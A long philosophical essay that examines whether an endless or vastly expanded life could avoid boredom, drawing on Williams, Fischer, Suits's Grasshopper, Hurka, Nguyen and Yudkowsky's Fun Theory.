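Williams argued that people have good reason to avoid death as long as they have categorical desires, which give them a reason to go on living. A woman who longs to finish her opera, for example, has a reason not to die first. Other desires are conditional on being alive. Someone with toothache wants to see a dentist because she expects to be alive tomorrow, but she could want this and still wish she were dead.

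Williams thought an endless life would be worth wanting only if it met two conditions. The person living the later life must be the same individual, and that life must fit her aims well enough for her to want it. Fischer (2016), in *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*, the Polish translation of a 1994 article, calls these the identity condition and the attractiveness condition.

Williams then posed a dilemma. If her character stays the same, her categorical desires eventually run out. If it changes enough to give her new ones, it is unclear how she should judge the later life by the aims she has now. For example, a composer who cares above all about string quartets may have nothing left to say in that form after writing five thousand. She could turn into someone who cares only about breeding orchids and has plenty to do, but that prospect is little comfort to her now because she has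 no interest in orchids.

The danger for the unchanging composer is that new quartets will be worth less and less, not that there will be none left to write. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes the same danger for an art lover who has seen billions of great works. The art lover hasn't seen them all, but the rest are no longer new in a way that can engage him.

Williams also considered a life of absorbing intellectual work, which is close to the life of Banks's Minds. He doubted that the work would stay fulfilling if it were all that anyone could do. He also argued that people who lose themselves in such work can coherently hope only that the work goes on, whoever does it. Fischer replies that absorbed people stop thinking about themselves, but their experiences are still their own. For example, a chess player who forgets where she is during a three-hour game still has the experience of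 playing it.

### Pleasures that bear repeating

Williams asked the defenders of immortality for something that would make boredom unthinkable. Fischer argues that this standard is too strict because nobody applies it to a mortal life. People go through long stretches of boredom and even pain and still think their lives well worth living. An immortal could also alternate between friendship, research, music and sport. In a later essay, *Life Is Good*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, Fischer compares this to a farmer rotating crops, a comparison he borrows from Kierkegaard.

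Crop rotation works because the soil recovers, and rotating between projects likewise depends on interest recovering. If each project permanently lost a little of its interest every time, alternating between ten of them would only slow the decline. Fischer's position therefore depends on some pleasures recovering fully, and he argues that they do.

He separates self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Someone afraid of heights might climb Mount Whitney to prove that she can, feel deeply satisfied, and never want to climb another mountain. Winning a particular race or prize can be self-exhausting too. Repeatable pleasures, such as good food, sex and beautiful music, satisfy people fully at the time, but people want them again later. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) stresses that these pleasures need suitable spacing, so tiring of a favourite meal eaten three times a day doesn't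 show that the pleasure isn't repeatable.

Nobody has lived long enough to show that such pleasures recover completely. Suppose hearing a favourite quartet is worth 10 units the first time, and someone hears it once a year:

| Permanent loss at each hearing | Worth after 60 hearings | Total worth of endless hearings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | No limit |
| 0.1% | 9.4 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 5.5 | 1,000 |

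If each hearing were worth 0.1% less than the one before, a listener might not notice any change in 60 years, yet an endless series of hearings would be worth only as much as a thousand first hearings. Ordinary experience of music fits both Fischer's view and this slow decline.

If Fischer is right, enjoyment doesn't need a supply of new things, so it could continue even if creative work had ended. This supports only the part of the asymmetry claim that concerns enjoyment. It also doesn't distinguish enjoyment from problem-solving, since many people happily do a crossword every morning, and each crossword has a correct solution.

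### Whether pleasure is a reason to go on

Some repeatable pleasures seem to satisfy only conditional desires. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had drunk water for sixty-two years and still loved it. Thirst is a reason to drink for someone who will be alive anyway, but few people would stay alive in order to drink water. Williams could therefore accept Lamont's example without giving up his argument.

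Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin's better examples are outward-looking projects, such as curing diseases, writing novels and caring for friends. New diseases and novels keep appearing, and someone who has lived more can find new insights in an old novel. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that Williams and Kagan instead picture life's projects as a library with a fixed number of books, which a reader must eventually finish. They also accuse Kagan of treating art as if people valued it only for information. They say it would be bizarre for someone to announce that she had made many friends and got everything there was to get out of friendship.

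Friendship is a stronger example than curing disease, because a doctor who works to end disease hopes that her project will run out. A new friend can matter even if she is much like an old one, because people care about a particular person and not just a type. It is less clear that people care about quartets in this way. A composer may love the quartet she is writing now, but if it closely resembles four thousand others, she could reasonably wonder why she should finish it.

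In *Life Is Good*, Fischer goes further and argues that a life without any projects could still be worth choosing. He compares it to a long flight on which a passenger has forgotten her novel. She is bored, but she does crosswords, looks forward to the meals, and doesn't want the plane to explode. He adds that animals have no projects of the kind that give human lives meaning, but an early death can still be bad for them because it deprives them of pleasure.

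This may be a good reason not to die, but the passenger example shows only that a dull life can be better than none. The asymmetry claim is the much stronger claim that a far more intelligent mind would find creative work worth doing.

Fischer also uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Every Monday, a healthy person chooses between another week of life and a painless death. Fischer says he would always choose the week, and that this is equivalent to choosing to live forever. But he is predicting what he would choose ten thousand years from now from the experience of one ordinary lifetime. If Williams is right, the person making that choice would no longer feel as Fischer does now.

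### What the psychology of boredom can show

Elina's story is fiction, so philosophers have looked to psychology for evidence about real people. Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, distinguish situational boredom, which ends with its cause, such as a slow lecture, from habitual boredom, which persists from one situation to the next. They argue that, on a realistic account of how boredom arises, Williams gives no persuasive reason why an immortal would have to suffer from it.

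Psychologists also distinguish passing boredom from a general tendency to be bored. They have measured the tendency since 1986 with a questionnaire by Farmer and Sundberg, and people with high scores tend to report more depression, anxiety, anger and apathy. Some people are bored with everything at twenty, when they have hardly done anything, so this kind of boredom can't always come from having done too much, and Elina's may come from a treatable illness.

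The research shows that habitual boredom can have other causes, but none of the people studied had lived for centuries, as Makropulos had, so it can't rule out that centuries of repetition would also cause it. Elpidorou writes in *The Moral Significance of Boredom* that with enough repetition people can find almost anything boring, even what they hold most dear, but he doesn't say that the boredom has to be permanent.

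The philosopher Samuel Scheffler objects to Williams that if repetition wears people out, it threatens finite lives too, according to IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology. Elina had lived only for centuries when she lost interest. The objection makes Williams's argument more relevant to a universe with constant dark energy, where nobody can live forever but a civilisation might last for a very long time.

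A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion: a few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This argument is strong against an irreversible choice, but weaker against an elixir like Elina's, which wears off after three hundred years, because anyone who found they didn't enjoy such a long life could refuse the next dose.

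### Whether endless time removes the urgency

An immortal might still care about her projects but never get round to them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call this motivation-boredom, and trace the worry to writers such as Todd May, who says that without death there would always be time. Philosophy Now's *Who Wants to Live Forever* raises the question of whether many religions and philosophies would lose their force if human life were endless. In Cave and Fischer's *Should You Choose to Live Forever*, a book-length debate, Stephen Cave counts boredom and meaninglessness among the problems an immortal would face. He had earlier argued that time would lose its value if people had an infinite amount of it.

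Elina's elixir protected her from ageing but not from fatal accidents, so she still had reason to start her novel rather than put it off forever. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that someone immune to ageing and disease would live for 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident. If the risk stayed constant, she would have about a 95% chance of surviving three centuries, but only about one chance in 6,000 of surviving 50,000 years.

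Even someone who could not die would miss some opportunities by waiting. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin give the examples of seeing the pyramids, which are crumbling, and a child's first steps. Creative work has fewer natural deadlines. A composer who could not die might put off her next quartet for a thousand years and lose only the pleasure of having written it sooner, unless she was writing it for someone mortal.

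### Forgetting and starting again

Bruckner (2012), in *Against the Tedium of Immortality*, gives three reasons why an immortal human need not get bored. People forget what they have done, so old experiences can feel fresh again. Desires they once satisfied often return after a long enough break, even when they remember satisfying them. And people keep inventing new pastimes, careers and ways of life.

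Enough forgetting would certainly prevent boredom. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *goldfish pool immortality*, quotes a Neil Gaiman short story in which a man claims that goldfish remember only the last thirty seconds, so every lap of the pool surprises them. To readers who object that they weren't imagining this kind of immortality, Schwitzgebel replies, "Weren't you?" His question is fair because a human brain has a limited size and would have to forget most of a very long life. Belshaw (2015), in *Immortality, Memory and Imagination*, similarly argues that boredom requires a powerful memory and imagination, so a creature that could not look far back or far ahead would be at less risk of it.

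How much forgetting helps depends on what makes an experience valuable. In Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity, rediscovering a forgotten rule adds nothing to a learner's total reward. But someone who reads a detective novel for enjoyment can enjoy it again once she has forgotten who did it. If the point of creating is to add something to the world, creating is closer to rediscovering the rule. A composer who forgets her first quartet and writes it again has the pleasure of composing it twice but adds only one quartet to the world.

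Bruckner's appeal to ingenuity avoids this problem, because new pastimes really are new. But it depends on people continuing to invent pastimes worth taking up. It also requires an immortal to become a different sort of person from time to time, which brings back the second half of Williams's dilemma. Bruckner replies that so much variety is compatible with having one character and being one person.

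### What boredom is for

Boredom is unpleasant, but Elpidorou (2014), in *The bright side of boredom*, complains that most theorists have described only one side of it. In *The Quiet Alarm* (2015), he compares boredom to pain and describes Edward Gibson, an American performer of the 1920s who let audience members stick fifty or sixty pins into him. Gibson said he had never felt pain apart from headaches. When he burned himself on a stove, he noticed only because he smelled his own skin.

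A person who never got bored might be in similar trouble. Psychologists describe a bored person as dissatisfied, unable to keep her attention on what she is doing and inclined to find it meaningless. These feelings push her to look for something else to do. A researcher reading her seventh paper with the same result, for example, gets restless because her attention would be more useful elsewhere. Without that restlessness, she might keep reading such papers long after she had stopped learning from them.

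On this account, Elina's boredom is puzzling. The signal is useful when there is something better to do, but she finds everything equally pointless. One possibility is that her alarm is faulty and goes off whatever she does, in which case the remedy is to repair it. The other is that it is accurate and she really has nothing left that is worth doing. Switching it off would then make her feel better without giving her a reason to live, just as numbing a burned hand doesn't heal it. Williams's argument needs the second possibility, so it has to be about reasons as well as feelings. (Yudkowsky's fun theory considers minds that edit out their own boredom.)

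A mind built differently might not need to feel bored. Schmidhuber's learner stops getting a reward when it stops learning, and moves on to something else without distress. But every mind with limited time needs some way to notice that an activity has stopped being worthwhile, or it will waste effort.

Fischer remarks in a footnote that Williams must have meant his claim to apply only to creatures like us, because otherwise it would imply that God is bored. Elina's case is therefore weak evidence about artificial minds. Her dilemma could still arise for them if they had a fixed set of aims and could use them up.

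### A mind that has to grow

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in 1993 that a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever. After a few thousand years, he thought, it would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person.

An exact repetition need not come nearly so soon. Even a 400-bit memory can take an astronomical number of steps to repeat, and a human brain stores far more. Vinge's claim is more plausible if it is about resemblance. Imagine an immortal who takes up the violin every five hundred years, falls in love with it, gives it up and forgets that she ever played. Each time feels like the first to her, but her biographer would soon have little new to record.

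Vinge concluded that a mind would have to grow to live indefinitely. Keeping all its memories might not take much material. If it needed another human brain's worth of matter (about 1.4 kilograms) for every century, it would need 14 million tonnes after a trillion years, roughly the mass of a rock 220 metres across. But a mind that remembered everything would lose the benefit of forgetting, and could end up like Elina. The mind would also need new abilities, such as hearing differences between pieces of music that had once sounded the same.

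Growth of this kind seems to answer the first half of Williams's dilemma, since a mind that can understand and enjoy more has more to care about. Vinge saw that it also raises a problem like the second half. He asked what fellow-feeling such a mind, once it had become great enough, could have with the person it had been.

The identity condition is probably the easier to meet. Tanyi and Karlander (2013), in *Immortal Curiosity*, point out that a theory of identity based on memory can allow almost any change of character. On a theory based on physical continuity, a change in someone's categorical desires doesn't normally make her a different person, because it doesn't affect her body. But they note that Williams explicitly required more than identity. The composer could be the same person as the future orchid breeder and still have no reason to look forward to breeding orchids.

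Ordinary lives contain changes like this. A six-year-old who cares most about trains can't appreciate most of what will matter to her at forty, yet few people think she has no reason to grow up. Williams could reply that a child's character is still forming, and that a few decades of change is very little compared with eternity. If someone replaced 1% of her aims every decade, she would hardly notice, but she would have only 37% of her original aims after 1,000 years and about 0.004% after 10,000.

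A mind can grow without replacing what was already there. Vinge expected the later mind to be everything the original was, and vastly more. If a mind doubled in size every century and kept all its aims, after 1,000 years it would be 1,024 times as large and still have the original ones. (It could not double for long. Starting from 1.4 kilograms, it would outweigh all the ordinary matter in the observable universe in less than 18,000 years.) The composer's love of quartets might still guide what this mind did, or the mind might be fond of it but no longer act on it. The composer would clearly have reason to want the later life only if that love still guided it.

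Her chances are better if one of her present aims is open-ended. Someone who wants to understand music more deeply has a reason to want a greater mind, even though she can't foresee what it will enjoy. The change would serve an aim she already has, so the second half of the dilemma would be a much weaker objection. She could still lose that wish, as Elina lost interest in everything, and she could keep fulfilling it only if there were more in music to understand. This reason to want a greater mind isn't limited to people who create things, since a mathematician who wants to understand numbers more deeply has it too.

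## Suits's Grasshopper: playing games when nothing needs doing

Elina Makropulos lived for centuries and found nothing worth doing with the time. The philosopher Bernard Suits (1925–2007), who taught at the University of Waterloo in Canada, imagined a society in which nothing needs doing and argued that its members would play games. *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978) is a dialogue based on Aesop's fable about the ants who work all summer while the grasshopper plays. Suits's Grasshopper would rather starve than work, and he spends his last days explaining to his disciples what a game is and why a life of games is "the ideal of existence".

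### Unnecessary obstacles

Ludwig Wittgenstein had used games as his main example of a concept that nobody can define. Suits thought Wittgenstein hadn't looked hard enough. In his view, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition has four parts, which golf illustrates:

- **Goal:** The ball has to end up in a hole in the ground. Someone who had never heard of golf could understand this goal and achieve it.
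- **Permitted means:** The golfer may move the ball only by hitting it with a club.
- **Rules that bar efficient means:** She may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
- **Acceptance of the rules:** She accepts these restrictions because she couldn't play golf without them.

Within the rules, the golfer tries to take as few strokes as possible. In *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas, 2006), Hurka contrasts her with a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game, because he wishes he could use a better method.

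A professional who plays golf only for money still meets Suits's definition of playing a game, because he accepts the rules in order to play golf, whatever his reason for playing. Suits therefore separates playing a game from play, which means doing something for its own sake. The people in his Utopia play games for their own sake.

### What disappears in Utopia

Suits reaches his Utopia by removing one human need after another. In *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, Yorke (2019) follows the argument through *The Grasshopper* and Suits's unpublished papers.

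| What Suits assumes | What nobody needs to do any more |
|---|---|
| Machines respond to people's thoughts and supply whatever they want | Work, trade and, since nobody competes for goods, government |
| New treatments cure every psychological disturbance | Look for relief from envy, loneliness or quarrels |
| Nobody can suffer evil or wrong | Help victims or correct injustice |
| Life has no tragedies or moral dilemmas | Make art, which Suits thinks takes its subjects from them |
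| People have all the knowledge there is | Science, philosophy and every other inquiry |

People would still play games if machines did everything that needed doing. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by playing golf and has no other need for it to be there, so a machine that put it there for her would be no use to her.

Suits's argument that art would disappear in Utopia is weak. A string quartet or a pattern of tiles doesn't need tragedy as its subject, and a novelist in Utopia could still write about the past. Losing a close match would also give people some hope and frustration to make art about. His argument that inquiry would end fails for mathematics, at least for any mind that works from a fixed set of axioms, because there will always be some true statement it can't prove.

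Suits then brings back some of the work he has removed. One citizen could get a house by wishing for it, but he decides to build houses by carpentry because that takes more skill. Another investigates a scientific question without consulting the machines, which already hold the answer. Both have voluntarily accepted an unnecessary obstacle, so under Suits's definition they are playing games. A composer could return to composing in the same way.

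Suits expects art to disappear and problem-solving to last, because people can invent obstacles even when every real problem has a solution. This is almost the reverse of the asymmetry claim.

### Whether anyone could bear it

Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of Utopia's downfall. The citizens persuade themselves that their carpentry and research are vital to human survival, and ban the machines that make the work unnecessary. He fears that most people can't find life worth living unless they believe they are doing something useful. If someone convinced them that they had only been playing games, they would feel that their lives had been "a mere stage play or empty dream", and would vanish on the spot. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) describes this as a choice between delusion and oblivion.

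People still play chess, although machines have played better than any human for decades. But most players also have jobs, families and other concerns, so their example doesn't show that games alone would be enough for people.

Suits's sequel, *Return of the Grasshopper*, which came out in full only after his death, turns the Grasshopper's fear into a theory of history. According to the manuscripts that Yorke quotes, Utopia "is found only to be thrown away again and again". An unpublished myth by Suits explains how this could happen. The bored inhabitants of a golden age impose unnecessary rules on themselves. Their descendants forget why the rules exist, mistake the hardship for a fact of nature and work to abolish it, only to become bored again when they succeed.

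This society starts afresh because it forgets, like the immortal who forgets that she ever played the violin. It never runs out of things to do, but over many cycles it does much the same things.

In the first book, a cheat wants to win without obeying the rules, and a spoilsport cares about neither the rules nor winning. The sequel compares cheats to thieves and spoilsports to murderers, because Utopia is now a network of connected games that collapses if people stop playing. Suits also suggests that, because a game that never finishes has no winner, someone who treated her life as a game would want it to end, which is the opposite of what Elina's father hoped for from his elixir.

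In a 1984 essay, Suits described Utopia as "logically inevitable" rather than ideally desirable. He argued that people work so that they won't have to work, and will therefore finish, given enough time. The conclusion doesn't follow if, as David Deutsch argues, every solution raises new problems.

### Whether Utopia has room for games

Suits's own definitions raise two objections. The first is that if only games can save the citizens from fatal boredom, they need to play, and the obstacles no longer look unnecessary. But a professional golfer also needs to play, to earn money, and he is still playing golf. The citizens need some game, but they can choose which obstacles to face. The second objection, about their motive, is more serious, because someone who plays only to avoid boredom isn't playing for the sake of playing.

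In *Are there really games in Utopia?*, Erspamer and Ridge (2021) find a contradiction that they say had gone unnoticed for 43 years. Suits defines an efficient method as one that uses the least of some limited resource. If Utopia has no limited resources, no method there is more efficient than another. Rules then have no efficient method to forbid, so nobody can play a game.

A game can create its own scarcity, as golf does by counting strokes. But to fit Suits's definition, dropping the ball in the hole by hand has to be more efficient than using a club before anyone starts counting. Suits could avoid this problem by requiring the rules to bar easier methods instead of more efficient ones, because carrying a ball takes less skill than hitting it 200 metres, even for someone with unlimited time and energy.

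### Why difficulty might be worth having

Suits's argument shows at most that games would be left when everything else had gone, not that they are worth playing. Hurka tries to fill this gap by arguing that difficult achievements are good in themselves. He thinks starting a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale mainly because it is harder.

He illustrates the idea with a deliberately artificial model. Each goal that someone reaches is worth 1 unit, plus 1 for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Suppose a climber reaches a summit from two camps, and she had to carry two loads of supplies to set up each camp:

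| Goal | Number | Units each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a load | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Setting up a camp | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Reaching the summit | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| All goals | 7 | | 17 |

Seven unrelated errands would be worth only 7 units. Hurka adds that a plan may be worth more if it needs varied skills or great precision, and that we may deny significant value to a plan that repeats the same kind of step.

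Hurka also thinks that loving a good thing for what makes it good is a further good. A golfer who enjoys golf because it is hard therefore has two goods, the difficult achievement and her love of it. Neither gets its value from the ball being in the hole, which is worth nothing in itself. Aristotle held that when an activity aims at a product, the product is better than the activity. For Hurka, games are the clearest example of the opposite, because all their value is in the process.

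But Hurka doesn't accept that games are the supreme good. He thinks freeing a nation from oppression would be a better achievement than winning an equally difficult chess tournament, because its result matters. Suits's citizens could perform every step of farming or medicine, but they would never feed or cure anyone who would otherwise have gone without.

In the same publication, John Tasioulas replies that play, not achievement, is the main good in playing games. If he is right, easy games can have value too, but it is harder to explain what is wrong with a mind that edits its tastes until it is happy to play tic-tac-toe forever.

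### Games as borrowed ways of acting

In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen offers another account of why games are worth playing. Nguyen thinks a game designer works with agency, a person's capacity to choose and act, as a painter works with paint. The designer decides what the players will want, what they can do and what stands in their way. In charades, for example, a talkative person has to make herself understood for a few minutes using only gestures.

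Nguyen distinguishes playing in order to win from what he calls striving play, in which people try to win for the sake of the struggle. In Twister, for example, players put their hands and feet on coloured spots until somebody falls over. Falling over is the funniest part, but it is only funny if the players are trying to stay up.

For Nguyen, much of the value of the struggle is aesthetic. A chess player can find her own move elegant, and a climber can feel the grace of her own movement. Hurka (2021) agrees that such experiences have worth but doubts that they add as much to a game's value as difficult achievement does. He finds it puzzling that Nguyen dismisses the achievement view because difficulty is commonplace. Friendship is commonplace too, and that doesn't make it less valuable. But in Suits's Utopia difficulty would be rare, because the machines would have removed it everywhere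 except in games.

The philosopher John Danaher treats a life of games as a practical proposal. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that after machines have taken over their work, people could flourish by developing skills and pursuing achievements in low-stakes activities, such as the games Suits describes.

Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), sets out an objection by Yorke. A utopia can motivate people only if they can understand what it is and how to get there, and Yorke thinks nobody can understand Suits's. If its games are like ours, they won't keep anyone interested forever, and if they are very different, we don't know what we would be aiming for.

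This objection applies less to Danaher's proposal than to Suits's, because mortal players don't need games that last forever. The players would also be ordinary people living among much more capable machines, so chess would still be hard for them, though not for the machines.

### Keeping the game hard

Difficulty depends on who is playing. Hurka says that tying a shoelace is not an achievement unless the person has a disability. His model, however, counts only the steps in a plan. A plan with ten layers instead of three, and two means to each goal, would be worth 9,217 units. Adding layers would increase that value, so a mind that could carry out longer plans could achieve more and more. But if the mind found the ten-layer plan as easy as tying a shoelace, 9,217 units would be far too high a value for the achievement.

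Making a puzzle harder is easy. Suppose a lock has a row of on/off switches, and the only way to open it is to try every setting. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so adding 20 switches is enough to keep a mind a million times faster busy for just as long. But nobody who has opened a lock with 40 switches learns anything from opening one with 60, so the harder lock is less worth opening.

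Opponents are a better source of difficulty. Two equally matched players give each other a hard game however good they are, and each has to respond to the other's new ideas. This stops working when both can play perfectly, as is possible in checkers. They then need a larger board or a different game.

A mind with no equal could handicap itself, for instance by playing chess with a thousandth of its computing power. It could lift the handicap at any moment, but that makes the handicap no more arbitrary than the limits people accept in golf or mountaineering. A golfer can pick up her ball, and a mountaineer can take a helicopter. Lifting the handicap would give the mind only the answer to a chess problem, which it could have had without playing.

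The exact handicap is arbitrary too, as is the number of holes on a golf course, but golfers still have good reasons to prefer a varied course to one with eighteen identical holes. A mind could likewise have reasons to choose one game over another, even if it had no reason to set its handicap at a thousandth rather than a nine-hundredth.

A more serious problem is that this kind of handicap switches off the intelligence that makes the mind unusual. A golfer can use all her skill with the club, whereas a mind running at a thousandth of its power plays a game that a much lesser mind could have played. It may still have reason to play, since on Nguyen's account it could value spending time as a different kind of agent, much as a talkative person can value charades. But the game is then no evidence that greater intelligence makes more things worth doing. To be evidence of that, it would need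 an obstacle that requires everything the mind can do.

### Whether designing games is a game

The Grasshopper urges people to start inventing games for Utopia now. Designing a game is not normally a game itself by Suits's definition, because a designer uses whatever methods work best. But in Utopia she could ask the machines for a new game instead. If she insisted on designing it herself, she would be playing a game, like the carpenter.

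The most capable mind couldn't do this, because it would have nobody more capable to ask. If it wanted a new game that demanded all its abilities, it would have to design one, and designing it would be useful work. So something would still need doing, contrary to Suits's assumption. The work would also have the extra value that Hurka finds missing from Utopia, since it would produce something good that would not otherwise exist.

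An activity can be both a game and a creation. Suits held that diving and figure skating are performances and not games. *On Judged Sports* (Hurka, 2015) argues that they are both. A poet who chooses to write a sonnet partly because the form is difficult partly shares the golfer's attitude, but she also wants a good poem. In Nomic, a game that the philosopher Peter Suber invented in 1982, every move is a proposal to change the rules, so the players design the game by playing it.

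Rust (2024), in *The intelligibility and adequacy of late-stage utopian games*, uses activities like these to answer Yorke. Suits distinguished closed games, which end when someone reaches the goal, from open games, which the players try to keep going. Children already play open games such as cops and robbers, so Rust thinks we can understand what the citizens of Utopia would do. He gives the example of a character in the television comedy *The Good Place* who spends thousands of years in the afterlife on tasks with definite ends, then joins the beings who design such tasks for others. Rust believes open games could hold the interest of an immortal community. Another philosopher, Steffen Borge, doubts that Utopia's games would capture anyone's imagination.

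An open game has no best possible result, because the players can always keep it going a little longer. That alone doesn't make it worth continuing. After two people have kept a ball in the air for a million strokes, the next stroke would add almost nothing. Designing games is more promising, because a new game can demand abilities that no earlier one used, but a designer can also spend centuries making small variations on golf.

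## Yudkowsky's Fun Theory: whether larger minds have more to enjoy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposes that an activity is really new if it teaches something that earlier activities hadn't. Centuries of small variations on golf would fail this test. He set out an early version of this test in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) and developed it in a series of blog posts in 2008 and 2009, in response to the worry that people who lived far longer and became far more intelligent would get bored. He uses "fun space" to mean everything that a given mind could enjoy doing.

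### What a Rubik's Cube teaches

Yudkowsky's main example is someone trying to solve a Rubik's Cube who has never seen anything like it. The cube's 20 movable pieces can reach about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so random turning won't solve it. A few ideas are enough to solve it, and *Complex Novelty* names several.

One is the operator, a sequence of turns that changes only a few pieces. For example, a player can turn the right face, turn the top face, undo the right turn and then undo the top turn. This sequence affects 7 of the 20 pieces.

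Another idea is parity, or whether a number is odd or even. A quarter turn of a Rubik's Cube moves four corners in one ring and four edges in another. Three swaps would move each ring the same way, so one turn amounts to six swaps. Any sequence of turns therefore amounts to an even number of swaps and can't exchange just two pieces. Yudkowsky discovered ideas like these from a cube he found as a child. He worked on it on and off for months, then learned with the help of a library book that it was unsolvable because someone had taken it apart and reassembled it wrongly.

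Solving a second scrambled Rubik's Cube may still be fun, but the solver already knows about operators and parity. Yudkowsky suspects that even a four-dimensional version would teach him nothing as fundamental. In his view, an insight is deep because it applies to many problems, so learning it makes many future puzzles less interesting. This is close to Schmidhuber's idea that a pattern stops being interesting once a learner can compress it. To get much more out of the cube, a player has to invent a new game, such as looking at a cube that someone has scrambled by a few turns and reversing exactly those turns.

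In Yudkowsky's account, each mind's fun space lies between the problems that are trivial for it and those that are hopeless. A more intelligent mind learns faster, so it seems to have less fun in total. He jokes that the solution would be to become stupid enough for simple tasks to be hard again, but he points out that a chimpanzee can't understand a Rubik's Cube at all. Learning makes some problems too easy, but it also brings others within reach. Someone who has solved the cube will find it easier to invent group theory, the branch of mathematics that describes operations like its turns. A larger or better-designed brain would bring still more problems within reach.

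### Whether the supply grows fast enough

For a growing mind to have more and more to enjoy, four things must be true:

- However intelligent a mind is, a more intelligent one could understand things that it can't.
- A larger mind gains more new lessons than it loses by seeing old problems as all alike.
- The new lessons stay deep.
- The mind doesn't learn so fast that it finishes the larger supply sooner.

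Yudkowsky assumes that understanding has no maximum and doesn't think there should be one, but he leaves the question for another time. He notes that the novelist Greg Egan seems to believe humans can understand anything that can be understood. If Egan is right, a larger mind might have no more to enjoy than humans do and only get through it faster.

Yudkowsky compares humans with apes to argue that the number of lessons grows with intelligence. In 2002 he inferred that fun space seems to grow exponentially with intelligence, but admitted that he lacked the mathematics to show it. By 2008 he was relying on much slower growth. If a brain of size N can represent about 2^N problems, he thought it would be enough for N² of them to be fun.

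The comparison with apes is only one data point, and it mixes the effects of intelligence with those of culture. A person who grew up without language, teachers or toy shops would never come across a Rubik's Cube. Humans may have more fun than chimpanzees partly because people have spent thousands of years making things for one another to enjoy.

Even if fun space grows as N², how long it lasts depends on how quickly the mind learns. The table supposes that a mind of size N has N² lessons to learn:

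| Size of mind (N) | Lessons | Time if it learns N a year | Time if it learns N² a year | Time if it learns N³ a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 years | 1 year | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 years | 1 year | 9 hours |

Some of this acceleration may be harmless, since a mind that thinks a thousand times faster also experiences a thousand times as much in a year. But a mind that generalises better needs fewer examples to learn each lesson, so it would run out of new lessons sooner, even in subjective time.

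Yudkowsky gives no estimate of this speed. *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series, advises people to get smarter only as fast as they can absorb the change. He also expects them to leave each level of intelligence with almost all of its fun unexplored. This works as long as the mind can keep growing. Once it had used all the matter and energy it could reach, it would have only the fun available at that size.

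He also considers whether the lessons might become shallower. A mind might collect every insight as deep as parity, then the lesser ones, until it had nothing left to discover except facts such as 845 × 109 = 92,105. He replies that any list of the deep insights known so far will be finite, and that nobody is entitled to assume the list is complete. But this doesn't justify assuming that there are more deep insights to find.

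Yudkowsky's positive argument uses the busy beaver numbers. No fixed program can calculate all of them, which suggests to him that each record-breaking machine behaves in a new and interesting way. With infinite time, a mind could learn an endless series of deep insights from these machines, none of which would follow from the earlier ones. He calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive.

The argument has a gap. A lesson learned from one machine might apply to nothing else, and then it would not be deep by Yudkowsky's own definition. The same might be true of the new methods that incompleteness makes necessary.

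### Peer's table legs

Yudkowsky describes the whole series as a reply to Egan, and especially to the story of Peer, who carves table legs in *Permutation City*. Peer is a mind running on a computer, and a program called his exoself gives him a new passion at random intervals. He spent 67 years studying the human brain, then wrote more than three hundred comic operas and staged most of them with puppets. After that he read all the higher mathematics in the library and proved several new results in group theory. Now he can imagine nothing more satisfying than finishing his 200,000th table leg.

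Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. He takes the story to imply that after a few operas and theorems, there would be nothing better left to do than carve table legs. One reader objects in the comments that the exoself picks Peer's tasks at random, so the table legs may have followed the mathematics by chance.

Yudkowsky's main complaint holds even if the reader is right. Peer learns nothing from the latest table leg that he hadn't learned from the others, and a mind that changes so little is "scarcely experiencing time". Another reader imagines that Peer has a theory of table legs, and that the 89,402nd piece of wood has something crawling in it that the theory can't explain. That leg would pass Yudkowsky's test, but such legs would be rare.

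*In Praise of Boredom* names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. Yudkowsky thinks that losing any one of them would destroy most of the value of the future. He wants novelty in what people think about and do, which is a level between breathing and thinking itself. He doesn't want people to get bored of breathing, which can't vary much and makes other activities possible, or of thinking, which is so general that it leaves room for enormous variety.

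Yudkowsky illustrates this with a conscious chess program. Every game seems different to the program until it can watch its own code and sees the same routine running every time. He thinks a mind like this could reasonably exempt its own routines from boredom. He therefore accepts some editing of boredom, but not Peer's, because carving table legs neither supports something more interesting nor has much room for variety.

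### Whether contentment is enough

Peer is perfectly content, and some people think that's enough. One reader of *Complex Novelty* is more horrified by an eternity of proving useless theorems than by an eternity of pure bliss. Mass_Driver, commenting on *Local Ordinances of Fun* (Alicorn, 2012), a blogger's reply to Yudkowsky's series, describes reacting to the comfortable classes in *Brave New World* with "Awesome! Can't wait." The same commenter would enter a machine that simulated an ideal life if it were guaranteed to work. The philosopher David Pearce expects technology to make boredom "neurochemically impossible". Ziesche and Yampolskiy, who report his view, add that even uninterrupted dishwashing would then be fun.

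The case for contentment is strongest if boredom serves only to alert a mind that it could be doing something more useful, because boredom then has no purpose once nothing more useful is left to do.

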